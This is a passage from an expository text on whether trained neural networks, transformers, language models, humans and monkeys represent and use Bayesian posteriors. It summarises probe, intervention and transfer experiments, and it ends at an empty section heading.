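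The hidden states can be chosen in more than one way. In this game, $f$ always stays between 0.54 and 0.70, so every forecast is a mixture of those two extremes. A modeller can treat the extremes as two hidden coins, but other pairs also work if updating from either value never leads outside the interval between them. For a system with three core tests, the possible predictions fill part of a plane. The hidden states must then be the corners of a polygon that contains all the predictions, and updates must never lead outside it.

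For some systems no such polygon exists. If each update turns the possible predictions through an angle that never brings them back to the same place, they can fill out a disc, and no polygon around the disc maps into itself under every turn. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* notes that there are systems with a finite number of core tests that no model with finitely many hidden states can match. An agent could predict such a system perfectly from a few stored numbers, but those numbers could not be a belief about which of finitely many hidden states the system is in.

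## What trained networks keep in memory

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations controlled by adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights little by little to reduce a penalty, or loss, on a large set of examples. The designer chooses the loss and the examples, but training determines what the network stores in memory. Trained networks are therefore a good place to look for posteriors that nobody deliberately built in.

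### Why training for prediction favours Bayes' rule

Suppose a network must learn to forecast coin tosses. For each training sequence $x$, the trainer draws a new coin, with a bias $\theta$ from a prior $p(\theta)$, and never reveals the bias. The network forecasts one toss at a time, which amounts to giving the whole sequence a probability $q(x)$, and its loss is $-\log q(x)$. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, work out which forecasts make the average loss as low as possible. The average is

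$$L(q)=-\sum_\theta p(\theta)\sum_x p(x\mid\theta)\log q(x)=-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x),$$

where $p(x)=\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,p(x\mid\theta)$ is the overall probability of the sequence. The bias drops out because the loss depends only on the tosses. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, finish the argument in one line by comparing $q$ with $p$ itself:

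$$L(q)-L(p)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\ge 0$$

The difference is zero only if $q$ and $p$ are the same, so no other forecaster does as well as $p$. If we split $p$ into forecasts of one toss at a time, each forecast is the posterior predictive for that toss.

Counting sequences helps explain the result. Suppose the bias is 3/4 in half the training sequences and 1/4 in the other half. Out of 2,560 sequences, about 150 will begin with three heads and then a tail, 135 of them from coins with a bias of 3/4 and 15 from coins with a bias of 1/4. The posterior is therefore already in the training data, as the proportion of coins of each bias among sequences with the same opening. Heads comes next in about 105 of the 150 sequences, so a network that learns this frequency will give heads a probability of 0.70, as Bayes' rule requires.

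A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, its memory, from each step to the next. Each step has the form

$$(q_t,\,m_t)=f(x_{t-1},\,m_{t-1}),$$

where $m_t$ is the memory and $q_t$ the forecast. After training, the weights that define $f$ stay fixed, so any learning about a new coin has to happen in the memory. Everything the past contributes to a forecast passes through $m_{t-1}$ and the latest toss, so a network with the lowest possible loss must keep a predictively sufficient statistic. The prior, on the other hand, is built into the weights.

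Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten coin tosses and plotted its memory along the two directions in which the memory varied most. The points formed a lattice very similar to the one for an agent that stores the counts of heads and tails. But the loss does not favor a compact memory, and they note that training the same network from different starting weights can produce different memories.

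Genewein and colleagues note that the argument also depends on some setting of the weights producing the Bayesian forecasts, and on training finding that setting. They prove that a forecaster with no memory cannot generally produce these forecasts, however powerful it is otherwise. They then tried a harder problem, in which the coin's bias changes abruptly at unmarked moments. On 10,000 sequences of 256 tosses, a recurrent network matched the optimal forecaster, which averages over many possible sets of change points.

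### Can each machine simulate the other?

Matching forecasts would satisfy someone who thinks behaviour is enough, but Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, also compared the internal workings of trained networks with those of Bayesian agents. They trained recurrent networks on 10 prediction tasks, with coins, many-sided dice and two kinds of continuous measurement, and on 4 bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payoffs. Each episode lasted 20 steps. They chose tasks simple enough to calculate the exact Bayesian solution, and after training the networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from it.

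For the internal comparison, Mikulik and colleagues borrowed a test from computer science. One machine simulates another if some function $\phi$ translates every state of the second into a state of the first, so that the translated states follow one another correctly and give the same outputs. An interpretation map is similar, but it translates states into beliefs. Since a network's states are lists of continuous numbers, they tested only for approximate simulation. They trained a separate small network to translate the states, then measured how far the translated states were from the real ones and how much the outputs differed.

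The Bayesian agents simulated the trained networks very well, but when the networks simulated the Bayesian agents, the outputs did not always match. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks' memories are not minimal. For example, the sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave a counting agent in the same state but may leave a network in two different states, and no function can map that one state to both.

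More awkwardly, translated states were often no further from the real ones before training than after it, an effect the paper discusses for the bandit tasks in particular. Mikulik and colleagues suspect a "reservoir effect", in which a large recurrent network with random weights probably puts each history into a different memory state and so keeps a complete, if scrambled, record of it. A complete record is always sufficient, and a flexible enough translator can work out the Bayesian agent's state from it.

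This is a general problem with probes, the simple functions that researchers fit to read a quantity out of a network's activity. Even a very simple probe can compute the quantity itself. If a memory is just a list of ten coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, a probe that adds up the entries will recover the number of heads perfectly, even though the memory doesn't store that number. An untrained network is a useful control, because whatever a probe extracts from it did not come from learning. By that standard, the similarity of states in the bandit tasks is weak evidence. The outputs are better evidence, because Mikulik and colleagues report that the overall computation of untrained networks did not resemble the Bayesian one.

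### Beliefs in networks trained to estimate value

Many agents need only part of what prediction requires. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks to output a single number, the total future reward they should expect, with later rewards counting for less. The tasks came from experiments with mice, in which an odour signalled that a drink would arrive between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds later. In one version, 10% of trials had no drink.

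In that version, a Bayesian grows more doubtful that a drink is coming the longer it waits. After a wait in which half of all delivered drinks would have arrived, the probability that no drink is coming has risen from 0.10 to 0.18. The exact belief state has 25 probabilities, one for each stage of waiting for an odour or a drink, and expected reward is a weighted sum of them. These probabilities are therefore enough to estimate value, but the networks' training objective did not include them.

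Hennig and colleagues used a linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of a network's activity, to predict the exact beliefs. The probe explained 61% of the variance in those beliefs in the version where the drink always came and 67% in the other. The figures for untrained networks were 38% and 41%. Training made the memory more belief-like, but the probe could explain well over half as much variance before training. Only the trained networks also resembled a Bayesian in how their activity changed over time.

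Small networks estimated value about as well as large ones, but their memories looked less like beliefs. This fits the mathematics of the even-odds bettor, which can bet perfectly without keeping its posterior. The activity of dopamine neurons in the mice fits a model that first computes beliefs and then learns values from them, and some researchers take this as a sign that animals compute beliefs. The networks complicate this popular argument in neuroscience, because their errors in predicting reward followed the same pattern without a separate step for computing beliefs.

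### A fractal of beliefs

The best-known evidence comes from transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token (item) in the sequence. In each layer, a component called attention adds information from earlier positions to each list, and then another, the MLP, transforms each list separately. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next token in data from hidden Markov models. These are processes like the dealer's game, in which a hidden state changes at random and affects what an observer sees.

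Their main example has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step the state stays the same with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. The token then matches the new state 85% of the time. An observer's belief consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. The point starts in the centre. An A moves it to (0.85, 0.08, 0.08), and a B after that moves it to (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

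Plotting the beliefs for all possible sequences gives a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. After an A, the probability of the first state is at least 0.37, whatever the observer believed before. Bayes' rule shrinks the whole triangle of possible beliefs into a smaller one near the first corner. B and C do the same for the other two corners, and the three smaller triangles leave a hole in the middle. The previous belief was also in one of these three triangles, so each of them contains three distorted copies of the pattern around its own hole. Each earlier token adds another level of smaller copies.

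Shai and colleagues fitted a linear probe from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the three exact probabilities, and the fractal appeared. It emerged gradually during training, and the probe's error fell as the network's predictions improved. A probe fitted to 20% of the data still worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the probe put every point near the centre, which shows that fitting a probe doesn't produce the fractal by itself.

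One can object that a good predictor has to contain this information in some form, and the objection is especially strong for this process. The probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of the first state, so the three next-token probabilities determine the whole belief. Any network with accurate outputs must carry these next-token probabilities in its final layer, where a probe would find at least a warped version of the fractal. But theory did not guarantee that a simple weighted sum would recover the state probabilities so accurately.

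A second process gives a better test. It produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. Suppose two observers know where they are in the cycle, and one has just seen a first bit of 0 and the other a first bit of 1. Both give the next bit a 50% chance of being 1, but they expect it to affect the third bit differently. Many of the process's 36 belief states share the same next-token forecast.

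The transformer kept such states apart. Shai and colleagues used the probe to read the states from the network, then measured the distance between every pair. Distances between the exact beliefs explained 95% of the variation in these measurements, while distances between next-token forecasts explained only 31%. A recurrent network that merged two of these states could never separate them. A transformer can attend to earlier tokens, so it's less obvious that it must keep the difference at its current position.

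One weakness of this result is that no single layer contained the full pattern. The probe succeeded only when it could combine activity from every layer, which gave it more material to compute with. The task also doesn't require storing the beliefs in a linear form, since a transformer built by hand solves it perfectly without doing so. Shai and colleagues say they tested whether the network represents beliefs, not whether it updates them by Bayes' rule.

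A linear probe also cannot show what the beliefs are about. The two dealers described earlier have different coins and different habits of swapping, but they produce the same distribution of tosses. If $f$ is the correct forecast of heads, the probability that the next toss uses the first dealer's bent coin is $4f-2$, and the probability that it uses the second dealer's 70% coin is about $6.25f-3.4$. Each probability is a linear function of the other, so a probe that reads one perfectly from a network can be rescaled to read the other just as well, and greater accuracy would not show which dealer the network's belief concerns.

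### How attention replaces the recursion

Filtering proceeds step by step, since each belief depends on the one before, but attention works on all earlier positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how one-layer transformers handle this. They used the same family of three-state processes and looked at the residual stream after attention but before the MLP. They found a fractal there too, but it differed from the one that the correct beliefs would form.

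Attention had added up a separate correction for each token. With $p(s)$ for the probability of state $s$ before any observations and $o_j$ for the token at position $j$, the halfway result is approximately

$$\bar b_t(s)=p(s)+\sum_{j=1}^{t}\big[\,p(s_t=s\mid o_j)-p(s)\,\big].$$

Each term in the sum is the change in belief that one token would justify if it were the only token the observer had seen. If the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.7 and the token matches it with probability 0.6, a single A raises the probability of the first state by 0.27, and this effect shrinks to 55% of its previous size with each step. The network's attention weights decreased at almost exactly this rate.

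Adding corrections differs from applying Bayes' rule, which gives repeated evidence less and less effect as the observer becomes surer. After five A's in a row, the sum gives the first state a probability of 0.90, but the correct figure is 0.81. If the tokens were as informative as in the 2024 experiment, two A's would add up to 1.29, which exceeds the maximum probability of 1. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the formula matched the networks closely when tokens were moderately informative, and less well otherwise. The MLP then stretches and squeezes the intermediate pattern so that it is very close to the exact beliefs.

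The theory also predicted that transformers with a single attention unit, or head, would fail on some processes. If the hidden state nearly always changes, an A now makes the first state less likely one step later and more likely two steps later, so the correction has to alternate in sign. A single head can't produce this alternation because attention weights can't be negative. On such processes, single-head transformers captured the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse, and adding a second head solved the problem.

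These findings help address the worry that the probe, rather than the network, computes the beliefs. A linear probe on a raw list of tokens could only add up one contribution per token, as attention does here, so it could produce something like the halfway fractal but not the exact one. The network must therefore perform the remaining step from sums to beliefs.

They also show how this network differs from an agent that filters. In a one-layer transformer, the finished belief at one position isn't used to calculate the next. The network computes each belief from the tokens again, much like Skyrms's diary-keeper. Successive beliefs roughly agree with Bayes' rule, even though the network doesn't produce them by updating a stored belief. Deeper transformers can reuse intermediate results from earlier positions, but not the final layer's output.

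### Posterior weights on known tasks

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, studied networks that must work out which of several familiar tasks they face. In the simplest case, each sequence consists of rolls of one of three biased dice. In the others, the network predicts the next item in one of three random chains, or the output of one of three linear formulas. For each task, Yan and colleagues calculated a task vector $\theta_k$, the average activity on long sequences from that task minus the average over all tasks. They found that activity in the middle layers is roughly

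$$h_t\approx\mu_t+\sum_{k}\beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k+\nu,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average activity at that position, $\nu$ depends on the latest token, and the weights $\beta_{t,k}$ are positive and add up to one. The weights closely tracked the exact posterior over the tasks. If the rolls so far make the first die 70% probable, its task vector has a weight of about 0.7. This comes close to satisfying even the view that a memory must have parts that stand for probabilities, provided that a direction in a network's activity counts as a part.

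Yan and colleagues then replaced the weights with random ones and compared the network's forecasts with those the new weights imply. For the dice, the average divergence was 0.03 with the replacement and 0.11 without it. For the chains, it was 0.06 with the replacement and 0.23 without it. Assigning the weights to the wrong task vectors left the divergence between 0.14 and 0.20, so disturbing the right region does not by itself explain the effect. Later layers use these values as weights, which no probe could have shown.

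A perfect Bayesian with this training history would be certain that only the three dice exist and could never learn about a fourth, but networks sometimes can handle tasks they never saw in training. When Yan and colleagues added many rare tasks to the training data, the networks began to handle new ones by tracking general statistics, such as how often each face had come up. They kept these statistics in a separate part of their activity, almost at right angles to the task vectors. Erasing that part removed 85% to 100% of the benefit the networks got from context on new tasks, but only 2% to 4% on the common ones. Erasing the task vectors had the reverse effect. In effect, the networks had two summaries of the same evidence, one suited to a narrow prior and the other to a broad one.

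In another experiment, the network read a balanced string of brackets scattered among random digits. If every balanced string of a fixed length is equally likely, the number of brackets so far and the excess of opening over closing brackets are enough to forecast the next bracket, but the network stored the entire sequence of brackets. The excess alone left 58% to 84% of the variation in the network's activity unexplained, compared with about 3% for the full sequence.

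With only two hypotheses, the posterior depends on the evidence through a single number, the likelihood ratio. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) looked for this ratio in two-layer transformers that classified a new point after seeing labelled points from two groups. When the groups differed only in spread, the network was right 83% of the time, against 84% for a benchmark that used the true likelihood ratio. Its outputs ranked the points in almost the same order as the true ratio (a rank correlation of 0.98), but they were not proportional to the ratio's logarithm. The ranking is enough for choosing the likelier group, but pricing a bet would also require the right scale.

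When the groups instead had different centres, the network reached 78% and the benchmark 85%. Part of that gap arose because the benchmark knew the true centres, which any learner would have to estimate. But when Chaudhry and Gadkari moved the groups much further from the origin than in training, the correlation with the true log ratio fell from 0.86 to 0.57. The network had learnt an approximation that worked well only on data like its training data.

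### Keeping separate beliefs

Harman's counting problem applies to belief states too. If five independent processes each have three hidden states, there are 243 combinations, and a full joint belief needs 242 numbers. Keeping a separate belief about each process takes only ten. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five such processes. Each combination of outputs was a single token, so the tokens did not reveal the separate processes. By the end of training, about ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity, compared with the 135 that a full joint belief would have needed. Larger networks with ample room for the joint belief gave a similar result.

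Separate beliefs about each part lose no information when the parts are independent, but they can't express connections between them. Suppose exactly one of two coins is bent, and it is equally likely to be either. Each coin then has a 50% chance of being bent, but someone who stored only those two figures would conclude that there was a 25% chance of both being bent, when in fact they can't both be. When the 2026 experiments introduced connections that separate beliefs could not capture, the networks still learnt separate beliefs first, which made them less accurate, and added further dimensions only gradually. Partway through training, a network can therefore be wrong about the whole even when its beliefs about each part are sensible.

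Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, extended this work to agents that react to each other. They proved that an observer who sees every action, and whose beliefs about two agents start out independent, can keep separate beliefs about them without losing information. This works because the agents affect each other only through actions that the observer has already taken into account. Transformers trained on such interactions kept separate beliefs, and a linear probe explained more than 99% of the variance in each. In a version of the game of telephone with five agents, where each passes its output to the next, the joint belief would have needed 124 dimensions to capture 95% of its variation, about 11 times as many as the network used.

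Hiding one agent's actions made the problem harder, because the observer's uncertainty about the missing actions makes the two beliefs depend on each other. In one set of processes, the exact belief needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8. The networks' activity also expanded, from an average of 16 dimensions to 27.

The same paper proves that any process with two streams of data can be described as two agents interacting. Separate beliefs in these networks therefore don't show that there were two agents, or that the networks model other agents. Ehrlich and colleagues leave open which description a network will use when several are possible.

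They also regard probe results as only correlational, so they tested whether the networks use these beliefs. In the part of the network's activity that held the belief about one agent, they replaced that belief with the one a different sequence would have produced, and they left the belief about the other agent unchanged. If the network relies on the stored beliefs, its forecast should change to the one a Bayesian with this new combination of beliefs would make. The forecast moved about 98% of the way to that target. Blending the old and new beliefs produced forecasts in between, as expected if the network has learnt how forecasts depend on beliefs rather than just memorised particular cases.

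The method failed for some of the processes tested. Evidently, a probe can find a belief in a place where changing it doesn't steer the forecast properly. Even the successful tests compared only next-token forecasts, so they don't show whether a network would correctly update an inserted belief as more evidence came in.

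## Tests of whether an agent uses its uncertainty

An agent can store a posterior in memory without it affecting anything the agent does, which is why some studies of trained transformers altered the stored beliefs as well as reading them. An agent can also make exactly the choices that a posterior would support without computing one, because it has memorized which response works best in each situation. As long as the situations stay the same, its choices look no different from those of an agent that computes with probabilities.

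### Changing one ingredient at a time

Suppose a dealer draws a new coin in every round, with all biases equally likely, and tosses it four times. An agent may then pay 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if the fifth toss lands heads. One agent works out the chance of heads as $(k+1)/6$, where $k$ is the number of heads so far, and buys if this is more than the price. Another has a table with an entry for each value of $k$, and has learnt by trial and error which entries make money. Both buy after three or four heads and refuse after none or one. (After two, it makes no difference.)

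Now the price rises to 80p. The first agent immediately stops buying after three heads, when the chance of another is 0.67, but still buys after four, when the chance is 0.83. The second agent keeps buying after three heads and loses 13p a ticket on average. This loss is hard to distinguish from chance at first. It takes about 50 such tickets for the average loss to be two standard errors from zero, which means about 250 rounds, since three heads come up in only one round in five.

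Some changes don't distinguish the agents. If the dealer announces that the coins now come from a mint that makes roughly fair coins, with a Beta(10,10) prior, the best choices at 50p stay the same and the table still works. But if the new coins favour tails, with a Beta(1,4) prior, the chance of heads after three heads and one tail is only 4/9, so an agent that can use the announcement should stop buying.

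In *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, Maloney and Mamassian (2009) argued that near-ideal performance is necessary for the claim that perception is Bayesian inference but is weak evidence for it. They described a process that combines cues almost perfectly but has little in common with Bayesian decision theory. As a better test, they proposed transfer criteria, which check whether behaviour adjusts when the prior, the reliability of the evidence or the payoff is changed on its own, before the agent has had a chance to relearn. *A Biased Bayesian Inference for Decision-Making and Cognitive Control* recommends this method as a way to prove a Bayesian model wrong, in reply to critics who call such models "just-so stories".

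### Transfer in human experiments

In most of the human experiments, people try to find a hidden target. They learn from feedback where targets tend to be, which gives them a prior. On each trial, a cloud of dots gives them noisy evidence. A Bayesian relies less on the dots when they are more widely scattered, and more when the prior is wider.

Sato and Kording ran a test of this kind in 2014. Participants learnt one prior with both reliable and unreliable dots, and then a second prior with only one of the two. When the other kind of dots came back, without feedback, participants immediately gave them a different weight than they had under the first prior. They had never practised that combination of prior and dots, so a table with one entry per combination could not explain the change.

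*Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* (Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues, 2020) used a harder version of the task. Its 26 participants looked for black and white octopuses, each colour with its own prior, and practised for 900 trials with two levels of scatter in the dots. Then a third, wider scatter was added. For the more variable octopus, a Bayesian's weight on the dots should have dropped from 0.85 at the medium scatter to 0.58 at the new one. Participants' weights fell slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. The weights also didn't fall with practice, which one would expect them to do if people were slowly filling in a new part of a table.

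In a second experiment, Kiryakova and colleagues told 12 new participants that one octopus tended to stay in a particular area and the other moved around a lot. They did give the widest dots significantly less weight than the medium ones, though still far more than a Bayesian would. Feedback continued throughout, so they might have learnt the new weight from it. A third experiment removed the need for transfer by showing every level of scatter from the start, and people still trusted the dots too much. So part of the problem was how people weighed evidence in general, which makes a failure of transfer hard to detect.

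Lin, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Are we really Bayesian?*, compared people with their own earlier behaviour. They used each participant's weights during training to estimate how variable that person took the prior and the dots to be, then calculated how much the weight should change in a new combination. The transfer score is the actual change divided by this expected change. If someone's weight should fall from 0.80 to 0.50 but falls only to 0.65, the score is 0.5. A perfect Bayesian with mistaken estimates of variability would still score 1, and someone whose weight did not change would score 0.

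The first experiment tested people on a new pairing of a familiar prior with a familiar scatter, and no longer showed them where the target had been. Average scores were 0.59 for people who had learnt two priors one after the other and 0.46 for those who had learnt them together, a difference that could easily be chance. A repeat with 159 new participants gave medians of 0.52 and 0.50. So people transferred about half as much as they should have.

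The second experiment tested people on levels of scatter they had not practised. The median score was 0.85 when the new level lay between two practised levels and 0.35 when it lay beyond them. A repeat gave 0.84 and 0.40. A Bayesian who had learnt how the dots were produced should do equally well in both cases, so Lin and colleagues suggest that people learn a shortcut that approximates the posterior and works best near the cases they have practised. The scores from this experiment are less reliable than those from the first, because many participants relied almost entirely on the dots, which makes their priors hard to estimate, and the researchers had to exclude some people with extreme scores.

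People can also use their uncertainty while misjudging its size. Kiryakova and colleagues compared three models of their participants' weights. In the best model, people allowed for their own error in finding the centre of the dots but ignored the error caused by the scatter. *Humans use underestimates of auditory spatial and temporal uncertainty for perceptual inference* reports a similar result for hearing. A more direct method is to let people choose which evidence to judge. In *Evaluation of Objective Uncertainty in the Visual System*, Barthelmé and Mamassian (2009) offered people pairs of noisy images and found that they could tell which was less uncertain and use this to improve their performance.

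### Uncertainty in the monkey visual cortex

Human choices alone can't show which internal state represents the uncertainty. Walker, Cotton, Ma and Tolias (2020), in *A neural basis of probabilistic computation in visual cortex*, looked for that state in two monkeys. The monkeys saw a tilted grating and reported which of two groups it came from. Both groups were centred on the same angle, but the angles varied less in one group, so a grating close to the centre probably came from that group.

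How close to the centre a tilt must appear for the monkey to answer "narrow" depends on how well the monkey can see it. Suppose the narrow and wide groups are equally common and have standard deviations of 3 and 15 degrees. If the monkey's visual error has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, it should answer "narrow" for apparent tilts of up to about 6 degrees from the centre. If the error is 8 degrees, the limit rises to about 12. The monkey should therefore answer "wide" to an apparent tilt of 9 degrees in the first case and "narrow" in the second, and it would get many of these trials wrong if it ignored its uncertainty.

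The researchers recorded the activity of many neurons in monkeys' primary visual cortex and trained an artificial network to convert each trial's activity into a likelihood for every possible orientation. A wide likelihood curve meant high uncertainty. They compared two models of the monkeys' choices. One used the whole curve from each trial, while the other let the curve's position vary between trials but fixed its shape for each contrast. The model that used the whole curve predicted the choices better.

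The image could have created this link by affecting both the curve and the choice. To test this, the researchers shuffled the shapes of the curves among trials with similar orientations and the same contrast. This kept any link that came from the image but broke the link within each trial. The predictions got worse, so random variation in the monkeys' neural activity carried information about how they would choose, even when the image was essentially unchanged.

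This result is much better evidence than a neuron that only responds to contrast, whichever population code the brain uses. But it is still a correlation, and lapses of attention could explain it. The experiment also did not test whether the monkeys could use the same uncertainty with a new prior or payoff.

### Language models and the next toss

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, an ability known as in-context learning. Several theorists have described it as approximately Bayesian. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this with a condition that holds for every Bayesian who treats the data as exchangeable:

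$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid Z_{1:n})\quad\text{for every }k\ge1$$

Given the observations so far, $Z_{1:n}$, the next toss of a coin and the tenth toss from now must be equally likely to land heads. Falck and colleagues call this the martingale property because it makes the forecasts a martingale. The predictive approach to statistics uses the same condition.

The counting agent has this property. After three heads and one tail, it gives the next toss a 4/6 chance of heads. That forecast will rise to 5/7 if the toss lands heads and fall to 4/7 if it lands tails, so its chance of heads on the toss after that is

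$$\tfrac46\times\tfrac57+\tfrac26\times\tfrac47=\tfrac46.$$

A language model might also start at 4/6, but move to 0.80 after writing "heads" and to 0.60 after writing "tails". Averaged over both possible first tosses, its chance of heads on the second toss is 0.73. This breaks no law of probability, but the chance of heads has risen from 0.67 without any new evidence. Falck and colleagues call such changes "introspective hallucinations". If a drug company used such a model to fill in results for the missing patients in a trial, the forecast for a patient could depend on when the model reached that patient.

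To test real models, the researchers gave each one 50 tosses of a simulated coin, had it continue the list many times, and compared the results with those of an exact Bayesian. When the continuations were 25 tosses long, most models stayed within the expected range, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Violations were more common over 100 tosses. With bell-shaped data, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly broke the condition in the main test, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian forecasts in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test that used sentences about patients' symptoms and diseases.

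Another test checked whether the models became more certain as they saw more tosses. If a Bayesian sees four times as many tosses, the spread in the proportion of heads across its continuations should roughly halve. The spread shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen only a few tosses. Mistral 7B and the largest version of GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

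Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Their data show this only for models from 2023 or earlier, and only if the models ought to treat the data as exchangeable. The long continuations are weaker evidence than the short ones because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 22% chance of going wrong within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. The researchers therefore relied mainly on short continuations and removed outliers.

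More seriously, some perfect Bayesians fail the test. In the dealer's two-coin game, if the first toss lands heads, an agent that filters correctly gives heads a probability of 0.645 on the second toss, 0.641 on the third, and about 0.625 on tosses far in the future, because the dealer may swap coins in the meantime. A language model has read many texts in which patterns change partway through, so it too might reasonably expect a list to change. A failure is therefore evidence that the model violates Bayes' rule or doesn't treat the items as exchangeable, but it doesn't show which.

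Passing isn't conclusive either, since the averager with a constant step size satisfies the condition without being exchangeable. But it would fail the check on how uncertainty shrinks.

### Transformers outside their training family

Nobody knows what prior a commercial language model has. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, avoided this problem by training small transformers on artificial sequences drawn from a prior they had chosen. They could then calculate the exact posterior predictive and test whether it also described the networks' behaviour when conditions changed.

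The first test compared two networks with different priors. One was trained on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, and the other on coins with any bias from 0 to 1. When both forecast coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, the network with the narrower prior had a total log loss 2.293 bits lower over 256 tosses. For exact Bayesians with these two priors, the difference was 2.290 bits.

The next tests changed the source of the data without signaling the change to the transformer. In one family of sequences, each of 64 labels stood for a pair of symbols, and the two symbols changed independently. Feder and Urbanke then scrambled the labels, so that the two symbols depended on each other when the labels were read with their original meanings. No source in the training family has this dependence, so a Bayesian forecaster with the training prior can never learn the new source completely. After 1,024 tokens,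 the exact Bayesian forecaster's loss was still 2.30 bits per token higher than that of a forecaster given the true source, and the transformer's was 2.31 bits higher.

In another test, the rules for one or both symbols changed after 256 tokens. A Bayesian who thinks the rules are permanent keeps counting the old evidence and adjusts slowly, and so did the transformers. For such a Bayesian, changing the rules for both symbols should add exactly twice the loss of changing one. The prediction was 0.345 bits per token, and the transformer's figure was 0.350. Any forecaster that treats the two symbols separately and alike would show this doubling, so it proves little on its own, but the transformers' losses also closely followed the Bayesian's before and after the change.

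A look-up table would do badly on one test that stayed within the training family. The test measures predictions after a token appears for the first time, when nobody has yet seen what tends to follow it. In one family, the tokens that follow other tokens provide a clue, because all the rules share an underlying preference for certain tokens. A second family offers no such clue. At one setting, a transformer trained on the first family did 0.793 bits better on these predictions than guessing all 64 tokens equally, while a transformer trained on the second guessed almost equally. In the hardest version of the first family, a forecaster that used only how often each token had appeared did 0.211 bits worse than the exact Bayesian, and the transformer did 0.012 bits worse.

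These networks had at most 26 million weights, and Feder and Urbanke warn that matching a Bayesian's loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior. Still, their results change how one should interpret a failed transfer test. The transformers adjusted badly when the source left the training family, but so did the exact Bayesian, because it had the same outdated prior. A fair transfer test has to give the agent some sign of what has changed, such as wider dots or a new price. A network with its prior built into its weights may have no input through which a tester could signal that the prior is wrong.

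### Known and unknown odds

Changing the payoffs to test an agent works only if the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) trained agents that, contrary to the usual assumption, do not aim for the highest average payoff. The paper follows the economist Frank Knight in calling uncertainty "risk" when the odds are known and "ambiguity" when they are not. An agent that maximises its average payoff under a single posterior treats the two alike.

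In their experiments on risk, an agent could see the contents of two urns, each with ten marbles, and chose one to draw from. A green marble earned a point, a red one cost a point, and a white one did nothing. During training, the draws depended on the values $V(o)$ that the agent currently gave to the outcomes:

$$\rho(o)\propto T(o)\,e^{\beta V(o)}$$

Here $T(o)$ is the fair probability of outcome $o$. If $\beta$ is negative, bad outcomes come up more often than $T(o)$ implies. With five green and five red marbles and $\beta=-0.5$, the agent would draw green only 27% of the time and lose 0.46 points on average. The bias has no effect when an urn's contents are certain, so the agent would learn to prefer an urn full of white marbles. Agents trained with $\beta=-1$ chose the certain urn most of the time, and agents trained with high values of $\beta$ sought risk.

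As with the two farmers and the drought, we can't tell from the choices alone whether this caution comes from the agent's beliefs or its values. The agent may believe the fair odds and dislike variable payoffs, or it may care only about the average payoff and expect red more often than the urn's contents suggest. The second explanation could be right, since red did come up more often in training.

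Ambiguity causes more trouble, because there may be no single prior that fits the choices. Suppose one urn holds five red and five green marbles, and another holds ten in an unknown mixture. Daniel Ellsberg argued that many people would prefer the first urn whether they were betting on green or on red. Preferring it for green suggests that they think the second urn has fewer green marbles than red, but then they should prefer the second urn when betting on red. An agent could make both choices if it considered several priors and judged each bet by the prior least favourable to it. If its priors put the chance of green at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, it would value a bet on either colour from the unknown urn at 0.3. An observer who took these values for credences would find that they add up to 0.6 rather than 1.

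To train agents to respond to ambiguity, Grau-Moya and colleagues combined 20 networks, each trained separately on urns with red, green and white marbles. The networks' estimates of an urn's value differed more when it held more marbles of a colour they had never seen. Another network, which received only the average and spread of these estimates, learnt to make the final choice from urns that sometimes held blue marbles. Yellow marbles were new to every network. The combined agent avoided urns containing them if blue marbles had lost it points in training, and favoured those urns if blue marbles had earned it points.

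The two agents had the same signal of how much they didn't know but used it in opposite ways, so an agent's caution doesn't show how uncertain it is. An agent that neither seeks nor avoids uncertainty may register just as much of it without having learnt to treat it as good or bad.

### What a failed transfer shows

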